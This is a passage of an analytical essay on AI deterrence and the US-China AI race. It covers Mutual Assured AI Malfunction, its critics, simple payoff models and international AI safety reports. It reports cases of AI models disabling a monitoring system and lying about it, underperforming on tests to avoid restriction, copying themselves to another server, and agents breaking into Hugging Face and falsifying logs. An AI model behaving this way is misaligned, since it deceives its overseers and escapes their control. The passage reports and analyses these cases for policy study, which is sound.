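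In Keay's simulations, a government usually used nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its own survival was in danger. The strikes were mostly limited and aimed at military targets, and they usually led to stalemate or bargaining amid severe damage. He reports that exercises with human players also suggested that the danger is greatest when a government faces regional defeat. This similarity supports the simulations less than it seems to, because the model had been given lessons from human war games.

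Keay thinks AI can map many more ways a crisis might develop than a human staff could, and so expose hidden assumptions, though he does not claim it can predict a war. The officers who imagined the war of May 1961 played it out only once. Repeated runs would be an improvement, but they would reduce only the effect of chance. Hundreds of runs of one model share whatever errors it has learned about how frightened leaders behave, and there has been no nuclear war to check them against. An official who wanted a milder answer could also change the instructions and run the simulation again, far more easily than the Soviet General Staff softened its models in the 1970s. If such evidence convinced leaders that a small nuclear war would probably stay small, they would have less reason to avoid starting one.

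## Deterring a bid for AI dominance by threat of sabotage, 2025 and 2026

If AI might one day let a country disarm its nuclear rivals, those rivals have reason to stop that country first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers.

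### Why a rival would fear success and failure alike

Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American project is close to superintelligence. The Americans might use it to invent weapons that could subdue China, perhaps including some that make its nuclear deterrent useless. They might also lose control of it, in which case it could kill people in China as readily as in the United States. Better safety engineering would remove China's fear of a loss of control but increase its fear of American weapons, because Washington could use an obedient superintelligence against Beijing.

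Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They expect that a state running a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards would lose control of it.

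They also expect governments to accept that risk under pressure. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A government that feared defeat in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more.

All of this assumes the winner would be far ahead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the gap between the United States and China matters more than when either reaches superintelligence. If Chinese systems always remain nearly as good as American ones, the United States is unlikely to dominate China. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* estimated that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal an American model if it wanted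 to.

Nuclear weapons might also protect a country that loses the AI race. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If he is right, winning the race is worth less, and rivals have less reason to risk a war to stop another country from winning.

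Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's centre, reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a small lead could become a large one while AI is recursively improving itself, when it might make years of progress in a few months. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for MAIM depend heavily on a forecast of how fast AI will improve itself.

### The ladder and the rules

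The proposal arranges a rival's possible responses as a ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage that slows or spoils the training of an AI model. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets. At the top are threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough.

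"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments should tell each other what each rung of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They should build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them to distinguish a bid for dominance from a service that answers customers' questions. They should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, which might not respond to threats.

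Hendrycks and colleagues take one of their rules directly from the Cold War. They want states to agree not to fortify AI projects against sabotage, much as the ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. They also think fortification would be impractical. Putting a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

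The standoff is supposed to be temporary. It would postpone superintelligence while governments worked out how to inspect each other's projects, and the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to do so.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a description of the current world. In their abstract, they claim that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing the leading AI powers. But in their executive summary, they write that states are "already approaching" such a condition, and in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they only expect it to become the default as nations become aware of the possibility. Of these three claims, only the first would mean that deterrence is working now.

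### How MAIM differs from MAD

| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving one state dominance |
| Who can see the trigger | The victim, by satellite, by radar or from the explosions | The developer, and rivals with good spies or inspectors |
| What carrying out the threat does | Destroys the attacker's society | Delays or stops a project |
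| Whether the threat survives a first move | Yes, if enough missiles stay hidden or protected | Perhaps only until the rival's AI can block sabotage |
| Whether carrying it out is rational | Doubtful, because the attack has already happened | Yes, if it is likely to work and unlikely to start a war |

Under MAD, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while sabotage under MAIM must stop a rival's project before it finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and call MAIM preemption. This difference makes the threat of sabotage more believable than a nuclear threat in one respect, because a state can save itself by stopping a rival's superintelligence in time, whereas retaliating after a first strike saves nobody.

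But prevention has to work nearly every time, because if sabotage stops four bids for dominance out of five, the fifth still succeeds. Nuclear retaliation can be less reliable, since it ruins the attacker even if it destroys only 80 per cent of its targets.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three analysts at RAND, argued in 2025 that the threat also has a deadline, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In his view, the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready for one at all times.

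Threatening a cyberattack can also make it less likely to work, because a state that reveals how it could break into a data centre gives the owner a chance to fix the vulnerability. This makes the most useful capabilities the hardest to advertise. A submarine's missiles, by contrast, still deter an enemy who knows exactly how they work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the contrast as a formula. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking pays only if success is worth more than

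(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth 1,020. If the enemy's submarines reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the prize must be worth 9,100. The paper finds no similar deterrent in a race to AGI. A state that loses the race cannot retaliate, and if the leader's system escapes control, the states that waited are ruined too. Holding back therefore does not keep a state safe, whereas in the nuclear standoff it did. MAIM is an attempt to supply the missing deterrent by threatening to sabotage a rival's project before the race ends.

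Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with MAD on seven of MAD's strengths and found that MAIM clearly lacked four and might lack the other three. They somewhat flatter MAD by counting clear warning of an attack as a strength, since the Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows that warnings can be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly point out that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been strained. Still, a defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that MAD is much more stable.

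### When racing still pays

A small model with invented numbers shows how much sabotage has to achieve to deter a state from racing for superintelligence. One state leads its rival by 12 months and is deciding whether to race. Racing takes 10 units from its payoff, and winning is worth *V* units more than holding back. The rival detects the project in time with probability *d*, and its sabotage then works with probability *s*. A resulting delay longer than the lead ends the leader's chance to win, while a shorter one only postpones its win.

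With a long delay, racing pays when

(1 − *d* × *s*) × V > 10.

| Chance of detection | Chance that sabotage works | Delay | Value of winning | Chance of winning | Gain from racing, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 18 months | 100 | 75% | 65 |
| 90% | 80% | 18 months | 100 | 28% | 18 |
| 95% | 95% | 18 months | 100 | 9.75% | −0.25 |
| 95% | 95% | 6 months | 100 | 100% | 90 |
| 95% | 95% | 18 months | 1,000 | 9.75% | 87.5 |
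| 90% | 80% | 18 months | 30 | 28% | −1.6 |

In the second row, very good spies and saboteurs fail to deter the leader. In the third, near-perfect ones barely succeed, and they fail if the delay is too short or the prize is ten times as large. MAIM works best when winning is worth little, as in the last row, but the case for MAIM depends on winning being worth a great deal.

The threat is weak in this model because the leader risks so little. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr making the same point, that halting a project voluntarily is about as bad for a state as being attacked, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which expects sabotage must spend heavily on protection, which reveals its intentions. In the second row, protection that raised the cost of racing from 10 to 30 units would make racing a bad bet, provided it did not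 also make sabotage less likely to work.

The rival can also threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project. In the second row, a further loss of just over 20 units whenever the rival detects the project would make racing unprofitable. If winning were worth 1,000, the further loss would have to exceed 300. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* that sabotage alone can only delay a determined state, so MAIM would have to rely on threats against things other than AI, which he thinks are much more likely to lead to war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, published the essay.

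States can repeat sabotage. A project that needs 24 months of work and suffers a three-month setback every six months will take about four years. If each setback is six months long, the project never finishes. Abecassis doubts that saboteurs could keep this up, because developers watch their models closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. He also points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept going at a slower pace. If both sides slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. He had not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

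The model leaves out loss of control. Suppose a finished project escapes control with probability *r*, and the loss from this is three times as large as the gain from winning. Racing then brings an expected loss whenever *r* is above 25 per cent, even if nobody attempts sabotage. This is Schelling's formula for the brink of war, with the AI project in place of the crisis. A leader who believed the risk was that high would hold back without a rival's threat, while one who put the risk at 1 per cent would ignore it.

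A government will also value winning more if it expects its rival to race and dominate it, because winning would prevent that. MAIM therefore works only if each government trusts its ability to stop the other.

### What would count as a bid for dominance

A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point on the way to superintelligence China would attack. An ambitious state could advance in steps too small to justify sabotage, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Abecassis adds that a developer trying only to make a better programming assistant will also make a better AI researcher, and that a model can become considerably more capable after its initial training.

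Hendrycks has proposed drawing the red line at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

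That example is weaker than it looks, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A national blackout would also be obvious, whereas nobody could be as sure that a recursion had begun. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. If so, states are already partway across the proposed line, and none of them can say exactly how far.

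Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival could then detect a violation years before it mattered, but states would also give up many harmless uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence.

### Seeing into a rival's laboratory

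A state that watches its rival can mistakenly attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives an example of the first mistake. American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

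False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and analysts identify 90 per cent of these bids but also raise the alarm about 10 per cent of the other projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct.

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI programme to count, but they may be poor measures of its progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models, and American officials said it surprised them. Arnold concludes that spies would also have to follow new algorithms and training methods, which do not show up in satellite photographs. Closer spying is also dangerous, because an agent who can see how near a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal what he sees.

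Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies but would get them only by making the threat first.

Inspectors would also need something to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, know of no comparable test for what an AI system might do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, but they call this speculative.

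### Hidden computers and sudden progress

A state might also hide its project, or spread it over so many sites that no attack could stop it. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and methods of training one model in several places. According to Mazarr, the RAND critics thought that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

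For now, Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer. The most advanced models still require billions of dollars' worth of equipment in enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat, and security at most laboratories is lax. But this vulnerability may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three people who wrote the Triple Risk paper, considers what would happen if AI made leading projects very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage. A state could then stop its rival only by bombing it, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

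The speed of AI progress is another difficulty for deterrence. Arnold and Abecassis fear that recursive self-improvement by AI could finish within days or weeks, before a rival noticed it and decided what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years under most projections. Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would threaten total defeat or justify an attack.

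MAIM therefore depends on AI progressing fast enough that a rival fears sudden domination, but slowly enough that the rival can find the project and stop it. AI may develop at that speed, but if it doesn't, the proposal offers little protection.

### From sabotage to war

A state might fight back if a rival attacked its most valuable industry. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war, in which case the United States would have deterred them from sabotage.

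The choice depends on how sure a state is that its rival's project will lead to domination. Suppose the state counts domination as a loss of 100 units and war as a loss of 300, and sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working. If it puts the chance of domination at 50 per cent, sabotage reduces its expected loss by 40 units, and is worthwhile if the chance of war is below about 13 per cent. If it puts the chance of domination at 10 per cent, the reduction is only 8 units, and the chance of war must be under 3 per cent. Poor intelligence would therefore make a careful government hesitate. A frightened one might resort to sabotage too readily, and the RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

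Hendrycks and Khoja consider it unfair to blame MAIM for this danger. They argue that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act, that sabotage is self-defence, and that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had named the practice. An escalation ladder that both sides understand, in their view, gives them a chance to stop at a low rung. Their point about the temptation is fair, but it doesn't show that announcing the threat in advance would make war less likely.

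The historical precedents are not encouraging. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which was also the target of Stuxnet, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A closer parallel is from 1969, when China already had a few nuclear weapons. Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites but never did. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that either might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as Kennedy risked war over the missiles in Cuba.

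### More than two players

Writers on this subject mostly assume a contest between the United States and China, but other states could also fear the outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They propose keeping the leading projects visible and vulnerable so that such a country keeps that hope.

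The more states are watching, the more likely it is that one of them stops a real bid for dominance. If three states each have an independent 50 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack rises to about 14 per cent. The victim might not know which of the three was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this doesn't matter, because sabotage stops the project whoever carried it out, but it would matter to a country that suffered retaliation for an attack it had not made.

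### The alternatives of 2026

Mazarr proposes replacing MAIM with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal from RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (This is Karl Mueller, one of the earlier critics of MAIM, not the John Mueller who doubted that nuclear weapons kept the peace.) They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

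Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and fortify data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid. Both draw on the Cold War. Mazarr treats a data centre like a missile silo, which is safer for everyone if no first strike can destroy it, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat it like a city, held hostage to guarantee its owner's good behaviour. The right comparison depends on what the data centre can do. Protecting one that only supports a strong economy calms both sides, but protecting one that could produce a weapon that disarms the rival looks like preparation for an attack.

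Wildeford and Delaney describe a third course, in which the United States would protect its AI projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Because it would keep an American victory possible, it would give China a strong reason to act early.

MAIM has become a standard reference among researchers. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, cite it as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. Governments have been slower to take it up. In an essay published no later than February 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. Chinese experts, on most accounts, expected a gradual competition and thought that putting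 AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

American public statements have tended to favour racing. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, in a remark reported in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They did not think China was yet determined to race to superintelligence.

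Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign AI projects and prepare cyberattacks, which means much of the capability for MAIM probably exists. But a secret capability does not deter anyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. In 2025, the only measure against a rival's AI that Abecassis could point to was export restrictions.

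## Could expert studies of AI danger restrain the powers?

MAIM relies on each government's fear of its rival. Governments might also hold back because their leaders foresee the same disaster, as in Nye's crystal-ball effect. That would require leaders in Washington and Beijing to believe the same account of the danger, and each to know that the other believed it. Two international bodies now publish such accounts.

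### Two international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. It is the second edition of a report that world leaders requested at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

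| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | More than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organisations | 40 members, serving in a personal capacity |
| American and Chinese roles | The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States; American academics and AI companies reviewed drafts | Two members from each country |
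| Estimate of losses | No counterpart to the death tolls in the net evaluations | None in its summary |
| Policy advice | None | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |
| Who has to respond | Nobody | Nobody, though governments discuss the findings at a yearly UN meeting |

The two bodies share people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the other project.

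The last row of the table shows the biggest difference from the Cold War studies. Eisenhower and Kennedy sat through the net evaluations and questioned the officers who had made them. The UN panel's findings went to all 193 member states before a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and its next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know", but a government can know of a danger and still do nothing.

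Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want the panel's assessments to take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Ressa said that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That rule makes the findings harder to dismiss but probably also milder, since experts disagree most about the worst outcomes, which are the most likely to frighten a government into restraint.

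### No test range for loss of control

Weapons scientists could measure one explosion and calculate the effects of a larger one. A one-megaton bomb is about 67 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and does the same blast damage about four times as far away. Fallout was harder to calculate, but the critics who challenged Schlesinger's figures in 1974 could change the assumed wind or shelter and see how many more people would die.

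Loss of control over AI has no comparable formula. Bengio and colleagues use the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They say its likelihood depends on whether the systems have the necessary capabilities, whether they tend to use those capabilities against people's intentions, and whether people give them enough access to do serious harm. A system that runs cloud computers, for example, has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers customers' complaints.

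Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on the first two. Researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Some models scored worse than usual on tests when told that high scores would restrict their use. In another experiment, a model was told that certain files were its own, and it copied them to a new server. But models failed at basic steps towards surviving on their own, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control, and listed the lack of detailed threat models among the gaps.

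Without an agreed model, moderate disagreements about each condition can compound into a large disagreement about the overall risk. One expert might give each of the three conditions a 20 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are met, and another might give each an 80 per cent chance, without either making an obvious mistake. The first would estimate the overall risk at 0.8 per cent (0.2 cubed) and the second at 51 per cent (0.8 cubed).

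### What a 10 per cent risk means

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 10 to 25 per cent. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to any civilisation-scale catastrophe.

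The institute later had 22 people from the two camps spend eight weeks examining each other's reasons, but this did little to close the gap. At the end, the worried group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

Critics object that such percentages present uncertainty as if it were measured risk, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A casino can calculate the odds at roulette from the wheel, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires. Nobody has past cases of superintelligence to study, so "10 per cent" can only express the strength of someone's belief. The critics are right about that, but experts needn't stop giving the numbers as long as listeners understand them as degrees of belief.

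Estimates of risk that don't use numbers can be interpreted very differently. In 1951 an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was disturbed to find that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

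Outsiders can also check numerical forecasts against what happened. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' optimism about AI, though being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't prove them wrong about its danger.

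A more serious problem is that these percentages, unlike the figures in the nuclear studies, aren't tied to a decision that a leader could make. The NESC told Kennedy that 63 million Americans would die if the United States struck first in 1964, which gave him a reason not to strike. It never estimated how likely a war was. "A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century" combines every decision that every government and company might take, so no leader can tell from it how much the risk would fall if he stopped one project. A closer counterpart to the nuclear studies would estimate the chance of losing control of a particular project, run at a stated speed with stated safeguards, and then estimate it again with the project slowed by a year.

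### Whether the break-ins of 2026 were tests

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise would be scored.

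Part of the February assessment, which used evidence published before December 2025, was already out of date. Bengio and colleagues had written that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and could not yet operate by themselves long enough to cause a loss of control. But the UN panel wrote in its July summary that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. The attack on Hugging Face began ten days after the summary appeared.

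The break-ins are useful evidence that AI agents will act against their developers' intentions outside a simulation, but they are poor tests of the larger danger. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, so the attack was partly what it had asked for, though on the wrong target. People also stopped the agents, so the incident could not show what happens when people try to regain control and fail. A hydrogen bomb test was controlled too, but it produced the same kind of explosion that would destroy a city.

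No one knows how to extrapolate from these cases to larger ones, either. A worried expert can say that more capable agents would have been harder to stop, while a sceptic can point out that the safeguards eventually worked and that companies will improve them. Historians disagree in a similar way about the false alarms of 1983.

### A war nobody wanted and a prize both want

Governments would resist even perfect evidence of AI's dangers more than they resisted the nuclear studies. Few leaders wanted a nuclear war for its own sake, so estimates of the damage gave them further reason to avoid one. AI, however, offers benefits that people want before it becomes dangerous. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel, and a government that stopped development would give up income, medical research and military strength.

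The danger from AI could also arise earlier. The nuclear studies may have discouraged leaders from firing their weapons, but they did not stop either country from building tens of thousands of them. If the worried experts are right, an AI system could escape control while its developers are still training or testing it, so restraint in using it would come too late.

President Trump has argued that winning matters most. Scott Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because doing so is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China also has reason to keep going. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

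The opposing view is that a race has no winner. Andreas Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the race to three games from Cold War strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but the worst result is that neither does. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other. Kluth thinks Chicken fits the present race best and hopes for a Stag Hunt.

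Which game the two countries are playing depends partly on the size of the risk, as a small model with invented numbers shows. Two equal states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 units, being dominated costs 100, and a loss of control costs each of them 400, whoever caused it. If only one state races, and the chance of a loss of control is *r*, racing is worth

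100 × (1 − *r*) − 400 × *r* = 100 − 500*r*.

If both states hold back, each gets 0, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should race only if *r* is below 20 per cent. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, leaving only the danger.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races | Game |
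|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Race (75, against 0) | Race (−20, against −115) | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 30% | 30% | Hold back (0, against −50) | Race (−120, against −190) | Stag Hunt |
| 10% | 40% | Race (50, against 0) | Hold back (−130, against −160) | Chicken |
| 30% | 70% | Hold back (0, against −50) | Hold back (−190, against −280) | Neither has a reason to race |

A study that raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 5 to 30 per cent would help somewhat, because each would then prefer to hold back if the other did. But each would still race if it expected the other to, because the rival's racing would create the danger anyway and joining in would offer a chance of winning. For both to hold back, each would have to believe the study and trust that the other believed it too. A secret study, like the one the Soviet General Staff withheld, could not achieve this.

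The last row, where a second competitor makes a catastrophe much more likely, is the only one in which restraint is safe without that trust. Bengio and colleagues say that competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards, which suggests that two racers are more dangerous than one, but they don't estimate how much more dangerous. Governments would probably learn more from such an estimate than from another survey about extinction.

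All of these games also assume that the players are governments. Kluth asks what happens when AI systems become players, since they have no built-in human instinct to avoid catastrophe. An expert panel can frighten a president, but not an AI system that is already out of control.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Some researchers think the comparison with nuclear war is misleading. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In response, *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model, because AI already disrupts societies through disinformation,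 polarisation and fake media, and the effects spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

This describes the present harms of AI well. It is less useful for a sudden loss of control, which could resemble an attack more than a failed harvest. The comparison is also discouraging for anyone who hopes studies will restrain governments. Scientists argued about nuclear winter for years, and the Pentagon kept its policies. When a danger is slow and disputed, a government has many opportunities to do the same.

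### The warnings and summits of autumn 2026

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers warned in a joint paper that AI progress might soon become too fast to control. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies were building AI systems. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported that, in some of the paper's tentative projections, AI would carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. On 23 September Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks.

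Warnings from AI insiders carry weight because insiders have seen unreleased systems and stand to lose money if governments act. But they may gain from persuading investors that their products are immensely powerful. Igor Kurchatov had a smaller conflict of interest when he and his colleagues warned Soviet leaders about hydrogen bombs in 1954.

Amodei had asked the industry to slow down together, or "pace the frontier". Trump declined on 26 September, the day after Xi Jinping ended a visit to Washington, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

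Yet the two governments had just agreed to talk about AI. They held a first discussion during trade negotiations that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. At the summit they agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

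Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought a likely case was an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected warnings only for more serious incidents, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce far fewer warnings. The summer's break-ins would probably have counted under Triolo's.

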